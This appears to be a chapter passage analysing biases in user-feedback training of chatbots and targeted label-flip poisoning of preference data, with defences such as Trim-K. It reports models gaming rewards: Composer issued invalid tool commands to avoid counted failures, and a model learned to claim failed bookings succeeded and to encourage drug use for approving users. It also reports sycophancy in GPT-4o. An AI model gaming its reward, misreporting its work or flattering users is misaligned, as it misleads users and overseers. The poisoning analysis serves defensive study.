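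### Who reacts, when, and to what

When a user means to press thumbs up but hits thumbs down, the error is random, and enough other users will outweigh it. *Selection* is a different problem because it affects which replies get a label at all. It can make the data misleading even if every label is sincere, no matter how many labels are collected.

Suppose that 1,000 conversations have five replies each, and that users react only to the last one. In 300 conversations the last reply is a friendly goodbye, and in 700 it is an ordinary answer. Users like both kinds equally and give a heart to 10% of each:

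| Kind of reply | Replies | Hearts | Share with a heart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodbyes | 300 | 30 | 10% |
| Ordinary answers that came last | 700 | 70 | 10% |
| Ordinary answers that came earlier | 4,000 | 0 | 0% |
| All ordinary answers | 4,700 | 70 | 1.5% |

A model trained to predict hearts from the text of these replies will rate goodbyes nearly seven times as highly as ordinary answers, although nobody preferred them. Comparing only last replies would fix this example, but it would discard four-fifths of the data. The comparison would also be biased, because a goodbye tends to end the conversation and so become the last reply.

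### Training on "Love" reactions

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to attach a heart, called a Love reaction. Han and colleagues, who work at Meta, call this signal implicit, though it is explicit by the definition above. They chose it partly because new users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active a week later. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of replies with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs up. People who already like the product would both give more hearts and be more likely to stay, so this association doesn't show that replies worth a heart make people stay.

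About 0.1% of replies get a heart. The researchers trained a reward model, P[Love], to estimate the probability that a reply will get one. They used a million examples, with replies that got hearts over-represented at 10%. P[Love] scores a reply with a heart above one without 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average P[Love] score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests.

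They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with three reward models, weighting helpfulness at 0.7, safety at 0.3, and P[Love] at 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each of the three resulting versions answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| | P[Love] weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in Love reactions | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
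| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongly refused requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise is real but small in absolute terms, at about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. The 9.7% rise is less certain because its confidence interval runs from under 1% to 19%, and the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one user can send many.

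Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because a Bradley-Terry score has no natural zero. Taken at face value, a gap of 0.25 means annotators would prefer the original model's answer about 56% of the time. This loss is modest, but it is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim to have raised hearts by up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety."

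The replies became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Both versions trained on P[Love] asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. With the larger weight, the model sometimes said goodbye at every turn, especially when the user's message was unclear. Messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have a heart, so this looks like the problem with endings in the invented count.

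P[Love] also penalised justified refusals and was poor at telling true answers from false ones. It would presumably favour B in the medicine pair, because B is warm and refuses nothing, so the other two reward models would have to prevent the dangerous advice. Filtering the unsafe examples out of its training data barely helped. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high, but they haven't tested this.

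### Four biases in CharacterFlywheel

Another Meta team reached a more cautious policy. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 successive versions of the models behind AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, which people talk to for entertainment and company. Their main reward came from trained annotators' comparisons. They also trained models to predict five user signals: continuing within ten minutes, a heart, a thumbs up, a thumbs down, and written feedback. They found four biases in these models:

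- **Delayed feedback.** Users rarely give a thumb to a clarifying question and often give one to the final answer, so the models favour long answers over questions.
- **Endings.** Thumbs up tend to come at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common.
- **Uneven ratios.** The balance of positive and negative labels differs between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A model can therefore predict the label by recognising the use, without judging the reply.
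- **Earlier mood.** The models rely too much on how satisfied the user already seemed in earlier turns.

Delayed feedback and the way a conversation ends directly distort a choice between two replies to the same message. Differences in rating ratios between uses and the user's earlier mood should distort it less, because both replies share the same use and the same history. They still matter if a reply can steer the conversation towards a use that gets better ratings.

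Version 12 failed in its live test. Average engagement among active users fell by 2.9%, and the share of time periods in which people used the product hardly changed. Its win rate against its predecessor was 70.7% under a reward model trained on user traffic, above the usual 50–65%, but only 43.7% under one trained on internal conversations. Nie and colleagues blame overfitting to the reward model. They now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning. It's unclear how much the user signals contributed to the failure, since the annotators' comparisons supplied most of the reward.

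After this, the team used only the models that predict continued conversation and thumbs up, and used them only to help rank candidate replies, not as a reward in reinforcement learning. The system generates several replies to a real message and keeps the highest-scoring one if its score is high enough. The team then trains the next version to imitate that reply.

Ranking limits the damage because choosing the best of four replies can make any kind of reply at most four times as common. If 1% of candidates are needless goodbyes, at most about 4% of the selected replies will be. But this limit applies to each round separately. Han and colleagues also picked the best of four replies, but they updated the model about 10,000 times and still got the repeated goodbyes. CharacterFlywheel uses human review and live tests to check each version before the next round of training.

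### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals with different weights. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

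An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose a medical question has two answers, a correct one (A) and a friendly one (B). The primary signal scores A at 1.0 and B at 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores A at 0.4 and B at 1.0. If the thumbs signal has half the weight of the primary one, A has the higher total, 1.2 to 1.1. If its weight rises to 80% of the primary one's, B has the higher total, 1.4 to 1.32, so training now favors B even though neither signal's scores have changed.

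OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier and shorter post, says that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Neither post reports an experiment that separates the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the effects of the other changes, so the evidence does not establish the common claim that the ratings alone caused the problem.

OpenAI's automated tests looked good, but none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. A small live trial also went well. Such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which are partly what the new reward was training the model to improve. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because users liked it, a decision it later called wrong.

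Accounts of those warnings differ. OpenAI's post says its hands-on testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy. The Decoder, summarising reporting by the *New York Times*, says the team responsible for the model's tone had found this version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. In that account, the version did well in live tests because users came back more often.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would block releases over behavioural problems even when live trials looked good.

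### Training on live feedback every few hours

Developers still use live feedback. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a much faster process, in which Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its coding model on users' responses to the current version and can release a new one every five hours. In live tests, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

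A friendly tone probably has less influence on whether code stays in a project than on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating, but Composer still learned to exploit the reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model gave an invalid command to a tool. Composer learned to give invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, so those failures never counted against it. This is another case of selection, but here the model influenced which of its actions got a label. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid commands as failures.

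Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, because the reward didn't penalise it for not writing code. Meta's chatbot, by contrast, came to ask fewer questions. Both models moved towards what their feedback favoured, and neither result shows how many questions users wanted.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating harder to get away with, because people with real work to do will notice. That is plausible for an assistant that stops editing code, but users may keep an edit with a hidden security flaw because they haven't noticed it.

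### When a model shapes its own feedback

When a model is trained on users' feedback on its own replies, replies that win approval without being good can become more common with each round of training.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment on this with simulated users. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with KTO on the conversations these users rated especially well or badly. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In a therapy-like setting, it learned to encourage users who wanted approval for taking drugs or stealing.

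The model learned the harmful behaviour even when only 2% of the simulated users in the therapy setting rewarded it. It learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and behaved properly with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

Mixing in safety data did little, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using an AI judge to remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this stopped the model from lying about success, but the model began talking users out of the trip instead.

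Williams and colleagues designed their simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment shows what training does if such users exist but doesn't measure how common they are. GPT-4o and Meta's chatbot have since shown milder forms of the same problem with real users.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Claude that could leave users with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that don't fit their own values. The most common severe form, a serious distortion of the user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 of 1.5 million conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received an above-average share of thumbs up. Approval was lower where users had evidently adopted judgements or taken actions that weren't their own. Some who had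 sent messages written by Claude said they regretted it.

These are correlations, and the problematic conversations are more common on personal topics, where people may give a thumbs up more readily whatever the model says. These conversations also became more frequent in the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues note that the mix of people giving feedback may have changed.

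The feedback loop can also work through the conversation history. Nie and colleagues hid all emojis from their reward model and trained for 120 steps, yet the average number of emojis per reply rose from 0.2 to 0.48. The model was copying the style of earlier turns. In a live product, a previous version of the model wrote many of those turns, so the model can keep a habit after training stops rewarding it.

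Approval can also change because users leave. Suppose 60 of 100 users like flattery and 40 don't, and half of the 40 stop using the product. Approval among those who remain rises from 60% to 75% (60 of 80), although nobody has changed their mind. CharacterFlywheel's measure of engagement among active users can likewise rise when the least interested people leave. Its other measure also includes people who have stopped using the product.

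### Why correcting for flipped labels doesn't help

If a user liked answer B and gave it a thumbs up, the label correctly records the user's preference, so there is no flipped label to correct. But the label is a poor guide to whether the advice was safe.

Correcting for random errors can therefore make things worse. Suppose 80% of users who see B and 30% of those who see A give a thumbs up, and everyone who rates presses the wrong thumb 10% of the time. The standard correction subtracts 10 percentage points and divides by 0.8, which gives 87.5% for B and 25% for A. The correction is accurate, but it widens B's lead from 50 points to 62.5.

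The other remedies don't help either. Dr.DPO, Hölder-DPO and Dawid-Skene would all favor B because the majority likes it, and asking the same people again would mostly produce the same answers.

A developer needs different information for each problem. They can reduce selection bias by asking a random sample of users about randomly chosen replies, including early ones, though some people will ignore the request. They can detect regret by asking again after users have acted on the advice, and they can check the medicine answer against a drug reference to learn whether it is safe. CleanRM could use such checks as its trusted labels, but its target would then be safety instead of what users liked.

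## Feedback meant to mislead the model

*Manipulated feedback* is feedback that someone gives to steer the model rather than to report their judgement of the answers. The users who gave flattering ChatGPT replies a thumbs up were giving their real opinion. But a seller who wants a chatbot to recommend taking two medicines together might mark the friendly answer B as better only to change what the model says. In the record, the seller's label looks the same as one from a hurried annotator or a user who sincerely likes B.

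People who mislabel deliberately can choose where the wrong labels go. Someone who wants to change one of the model's behaviours can put every false label on examples of that behaviour, whereas careless errors occur wherever people aren't paying attention.

Coordinated feedback from sincere raters is a borderline case. Suppose 200 people who sincerely prefer short medical warnings agree to rate as many medical answers as they can. Each label reports a real preference, but together the labels make a minority look like a majority. A method that looks for wrong labels will miss this because the group manipulated only the sample.

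### How 1% of labels can reverse a topic

Suppose an adversary flips 100 of the 10,000 labels in a dataset. If the flips were random, a topic with 120 pairs, such as drug interactions, would get about one. If the adversary instead puts all 100 on that topic, 83% of its labels are wrong, but the flip rate for the whole dataset is still 1%. Even if the trained model gets every drug pair wrong, its accuracy on a test with the same mix of topics falls by at most 1.2 points.

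Losses built for uniform flips don't fix this. Suppose the better answer is obvious in all 120 pairs and the model treats the pairs alike. With 20 correct labels and 100 flipped ones, DPO settles at a margin of log(20/100), or −1.61, which favours the worse answers. rDPO, which corrects for a known flip rate, settles slightly further in the wrong direction, at −1.66, if the developer sets ε to the true overall rate of 1%. This is because its correction strengthens the 83% majority, as if random errors had weakened a real preference.

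Dr.DPO and Hölder-DPO might do better if the model learns from the other 9,880 pairs that accurate answers are better than friendly ones, and applies this to medicines. But if it learns about medicines mainly from the labels on pairs about medicines, these losses will discount the 20 correct labels instead.

### Research on poisoned preference data

Security researchers call the deliberate corruption of training data *data poisoning*. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, distinguish untargeted attacks, which make a model worse in general, from targeted ones. They point out that a large network can memorise poisoned examples and still perform almost normally on everything else, which makes a targeted attack hard to notice.

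Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, cite several experiments in which researchers misled models during preference training by adding new pairs or flipping the labels on existing ones. The number of bad labels needed depends on what the attacker can do. Someone who can only add new pairs may need a great many, according to a proof the paper cites, but in the authors' own earlier work a small, carefully chosen set of flips was enough. They warn that the resulting model may give biased, toxic or harmful answers. Preference labels teach a model what people approve of, so an attack can change the model's values as well as its factual claims.

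It's doubtful that larger models are more resistant to misleading feedback. Im and Li's smallest model was the least robust to randomly flipped labels, but a larger model's ability to make finer distinctions might make it more vulnerable to a targeted attack. A model that clearly separates drug questions from other questions could learn the reversed labels on drugs without any conflict with the rest of its training.

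### The effect of one flip

Yang and colleagues published a defence against attackers who choose which labels to flip in October 2026. It calculates how much each label would change training if someone had flipped it, and reduces the influence of the pairs with the largest possible effect. It doesn't try to find the flipped labels.

The calculation assumes a *log-linear* model, in which each answer has a fixed list of features, ψ, and a probability proportional to e^(θ·ψ). Training changes only the weights, θ. If v is the chosen answer's features minus the rejected answer's, the margin is m = β(θ·v − b), where b depends only on the reference model.

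The effect of a flip follows in three steps:

1. With the original label, the gradient of DPO's loss on the pair is −σ(−m)βv.
2. Flipping the label reverses the signs of both v and m, so the gradient becomes σ(m)βv.
3. The difference is [σ(m) + σ(−m)]βv. Since σ(m) + σ(−m) = 1, this is simply βv.

The flip shifts the gradient by an amount that doesn't depend on m. Since the model's current weights affect the gradient only through m, the shift is the same at every point in training. At a margin of 3, the flip removes a weight of 0.05 in the right direction and adds one of 0.95 in the wrong direction, for a total change of 1. At a margin of 0, both numbers are 0.5, and the total is again 1.

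The size of the shift, s = β‖v‖, is β times the distance between the two answers' features. For two nearly identical warnings, s is close to zero, so reversing the label has little effect. It is probably much larger for the medicine answers A and B. Reversing the label changes only the direction of v, so the developer can calculate s without knowing whether the label is right.

### Trim-K

Trim-K ranks the pairs by this score, removes the K highest, and trains with ordinary DPO on the rest. K is the corruption budget, the largest number of labels that the developer assumes an adversary can change.

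Soft-Trim-K keeps every pair but gives the pair at rank r, for ranks up to K, a weight of

e^(−(K + 1 − r)/τ).

The main experiment uses K = 48,000 and τ = 20,000, which gives the top pair a weight of 0.09, the pair halfway to the cutoff a weight of 0.30, and pairs near the cutoff almost full weight. A smaller τ brings the method closer to Trim-K, and a larger one brings it closer to DPO.

The regularised form of each method adds a penalty, (λ/2)‖θ − θ_ref‖², that holds the weights near those of the reference model.

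Yang and colleagues prove a limit on how far the gradient on the attacked, trimmed data can be from DPO's gradient on all the clean data. With N pairs, the limit is

(bias from trimming) + Kδ/(N − K),

where δ is the highest score among the remaining pairs. The second term is the surviving harm. At most K flips remain, each shifts the gradient by at most δ, and training averages over N − K pairs. The bias comes from losing clean pairs, and it is at most (Kδ + S)/N, where S is the sum of the removed scores.

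Suppose N is 10,000, K is 100, the removed scores average 1.5, and δ is 1.2. The bias is at most 0.027 and the surviving harm at most 0.012, for a total of 0.039. But by the same argument, 100 flips can shift plain DPO's average gradient by at most S/N, which is 0.015. Trim-K's calculated limit is always higher than DPO's because S/N is one of its terms. Trimming can still help if the removed pairs would have taught the model much the same as the others, since the actual bias is then small. The proof doesn't guarantee that, and Yang and colleagues say that their limits don't rank the methods.

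The proof bounds the distance between the final weights by dividing the gradient limit by μ, which measures how sharply the loss curves within the region that training explores. This bound holds however long training runs, but μ may be tiny, which would make the bound large. Regularisation raises the divisor to μ + λ and adds up to λR to the gradient limit, where R is the farthest the weights can move from the reference. A stronger penalty thus protects against the attack by limiting what the model learns from all labels, including correct ones.

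These limits also apply to the average over the whole dataset. An adversary could reverse the preferences on drug interactions without changing that average much. Trim-K would remove the reversed pairs only if their scores were among the highest in the dataset.

### Tests of Trim-K

The main test used 160,000 training pairs from Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), a dataset built from Reddit. The features came from a small, frozen text model. The researchers flipped 30% of the labels, either at random, on the pairs with the highest scores, or on pairs chosen to move the model towards a particular target. They describe this as a stress test, not an estimate of real attacks.

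The table shows the Kullback-Leibler divergence from a model trained with DPO on clean data, over 100 candidate answers per prompt. Zero means identical behaviour. The measure doesn't show whether the answers are good.

| Method | No flips | Random flips | Highest scores | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO + penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
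| Trim-K + penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Soft-Trim-K + penalty | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr.DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |

rDPO was easily the best method under random flips. Under targeted flips it was the worst, with nearly four times DPO's divergence, although the researchers gave it the correct flip rate in both cases.

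Trim-K's zero in the "no flips" column means little because K was set to 0 there. With clean data and K at 48,000, Trim-K's divergence was 0.018 and Soft-Trim-K's was 0.007. The "highest scores" column is the easiest possible test for Trim-K because it removes exactly the pairs that the attack flipped.

The targeted flips are a better test, and Trim-K did worse than plain DPO on them. It removed 48,000 pairs, but more than half of these were clean, and it caught only 42% of the flipped pairs. The share of flipped labels in the data fell only from 30% to 25%.

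Adding the penalty lowered Trim-K's divergence to 0.118, but the penalty alone gave 0.130, and WDPO and KLDPO both did better than either. Trimming by score helped somewhat, since removing the same number of pairs at random gave a worse result in all ten trials. However, staying close to the starting model may explain most of the benefit. Regularised Trim-K was 21.2 units from the clean model's weights, compared with 30.7 for DPO. Other figures in the paper imply that the starting model was only about 20.2 units away, so by this measure the best version of the defence was no better than skipping preference training.

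Yang and colleagues repeated the targeted attack on 6,000 pairs each from SHP, Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback. They measured divergence over only two answers per prompt, so the numbers aren't comparable with those above.

| Dataset | Labels flipped | DPO | DPO + penalty | Trim-K | Trim-K + penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 5% | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| SHP | 30% | 0.110 | 0.043 | 0.126 | 0.039 |
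| Anthropic-HH | 5% | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.015 | 0.039 |
| Anthropic-HH | 30% | 0.120 | 0.072 | 0.150 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback | 5% | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.013 | 0.024 |
| UltraFeedback | 30% | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.077 | 0.030 |

When an adversary controlled 30% of the feedback, the penalty again accounted for nearly all of the improvement. At 5%, which is already a large share for an adversary to control, the regularised methods were about twice as far from the clean model as plain DPO was.

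A developer also has to guess K. The guarantee fails if K is below the true number of flips, while a guess that is too high discards clean data. In tests with 20% of labels flipped, the researchers chose K by comparing each result with a model trained on clean labels, which a real developer wouldn't have. Even so, the chosen K was at least 20% of the dataset in only 15 of 36 cases.

The log-linear assumption is another limit, because training a language model's inner layers changes the features and therefore the effect of a flip. A pair that looks harmless at the start may matter later. The researchers tested a tiny neural network on frozen features with 30% targeted flips. Regularised Trim-K lowered the divergence from 0.213 to 0.115, compared with 0.141 for the penalty alone, and recalculating the scores every 500 steps lowered it to 0.106. They didn't fine-tune a full language model, so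 whether the scores would be useful there is unknown.

### Flips in a feedback stream

*Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) studies an adversary who can flip preference labels as they arrive. In each of the T rounds of a *contextual dueling bandit*, the learner sees a prompt, chooses two answers and receives a preference label. The adversary sees the answers and the true label before deciding whether to flip it, and can flip at most C labels in total.

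*Regret* measures how much reward the learner loses by not showing the best answer. If r* is the best available reward in a round, and r(a) and r(b) are the rewards of the two answers shown, then

regret = sum over all rounds of [2r* − r(a) − r(b)].

Di and colleagues assume that rewards are a weighted sum of d known features. Ignoring constants and logarithms, their algorithm's regret is at most

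(d√T + dC)/κ,

where κ is the smallest slope of the curve that turns reward gaps into probabilities. The first part is the cost of learning from honest but random labels, and the flips add the second. With 10,000 rounds, √T is 100, so 100 flips roughly double the limit.

The algorithm achieves this with *uncertainty weighting*. For each comparison, it calculates a number u that is high when earlier comparisons say little about this combination of features. The label's weight is then

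w = min(1, α/u).

A flip does the most damage on an unfamiliar comparison, where little other evidence contradicts it. The weight limits that damage because w × u can never exceed α. The developer sets α in proportion to 1/C, which puts a fixed limit on the total damage that C flips can do to the estimated rewards. But genuine labels on unfamiliar comparisons also lose weight, which slows learning and produces the dC term.

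Like Trim-K, this method considers only how much influence a label could have, regardless of its value. It therefore doesn't dismiss correct labels because they contradict the model's predictions. But if a pharmacist is the first to label a new kind of drug question, her label will have little effect until similar ones arrive.

No algorithm can avoid regret that grows with C. Suppose that users prefer A in one world and B in another, and that an adversary in the second world flips the first C labels. The learner receives the same first C labels in both worlds, so it behaves the same way during that period, and in at least one world its regret is at least proportional to C. Di and colleagues prove the stronger result that, for some probability curves, the unavoidable regret matches their algorithm's in d, T, C and κ.

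For the Bradley-Terry curve, the factor 1/κ is about 405 if reward gaps can reach 6. A refined version of the algorithm removes this factor from the √T term but not from the term for the flips, because an adversary can use them on the most one-sided comparisons.

Milder errors have a similar effect on regret. *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (Cheng, Yao and colleagues, 2024) considers people who misjudge answers but improve with practice, so that the error in round t shrinks in proportion to t^(ρ−1). It proves that regret over T rounds is still at least of the order of √T or T^ρ, whichever is larger. With ρ = 0.75 and 10,000 rounds, these are 100 and 1,000.

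Di and colleagues' algorithm needs an estimate of C, the number of flipped labels. Allowing for √T flips over T rounds only about doubles the limit on regret, because the two parts of the limit are then equal. That allowance is 1% of labels over 10,000 rounds but only 0.1% over a million. If there are more flips than the developer allowed for, regret may grow in proportion to T, so the model might never learn. The experiments used synthetic data, so they don't show how much the method would protect a chatbot.

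A model with low total regret can also be unsafe on some topics. If drug questions come up in 1.2% of rounds, the model can get all of them wrong and still have low total regret.

### Several imperfect sources

In *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) analyse M sources, such as annotators and AI judges, that all label the same comparison in each round. A source's imperfection is the difference between its probability of choosing an answer and the ideal probability, summed over all rounds, and this total can be at most ω.

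Their algorithm's regret is on the order of √(T/M) + ω, and they prove that no algorithm can do better than the larger of the two terms. Adding sources (increasing M) reduces the first term, which comes from random errors, but not ω, which comes from systematic errors.

With 10,000 rounds and ω = 20, regret is on the order of 50 + 20 with four sources and 20 + 20 with 25. After that, adding sources helps less and less, because the 20 from systematic errors remains. Pooling the labels as if they were unbiased can be far worse, since regret can then reach the order of ω√T, or 2,000 in this example.

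A small bias can use up the budget quickly. A judge that picks one answer 70% of the time when the ideal is 73% has an ω of 300 after 10,000 such rounds. The same ω also has to cover every source, so if one annotator always lies, ω is close to T on clear-cut pairs and the guarantee is worthless, even if all the others are perfect.

### Practical defences

A developer can instead limit what an adversary is able to do, or check the places where an attack would matter most.

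**Limits on each contributor** force an attacker to use more accounts. If nobody can supply more than five labels on drug interactions, the 100 flips need 20 accounts instead of one. The limit helps when the developer has verified the identity of paid annotators, but much less when anyone can open an account for free. It also restricts the pharmacist, who may be the only person qualified to label that topic. Agreement between accounts is a poor reason to relax the limit, because 20 accounts controlled by one person will all agree.

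**Checks by topic** can find flipped labels that are concentrated in one topic. A random check of 200 labels from the whole dataset would find about two errors, which looks normal, while ten labels from the drug pairs would include about eight errors. However, a developer has to choose the topics. If the flips all favour one company's products, they may be spread across many topics and look like ordinary errors in each. It therefore makes sense to group labels in several ways, such as by account, date and product as well as topic.

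**Held-out trusted labels** are the strongest of these defences if they cover the attacked topic. A random set of 50 pairs would contain no drug pairs about 55% of the time, so the developer should choose trusted pairs for each high-risk subject. These pairs should be used to test the trained model as well as the data. The labels have to come from people outside the ordinary feedback system, or the adversary may corrupt them too.

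For most developers, trusted tests on the subjects where a reversal would be dangerous seem more useful than Trim-K, which requires guessing K and did little without a penalty. A developer who finds an attack also has to remove the other labels from the same accounts and retrain, which is impossible with one-pass updates that store no labels.
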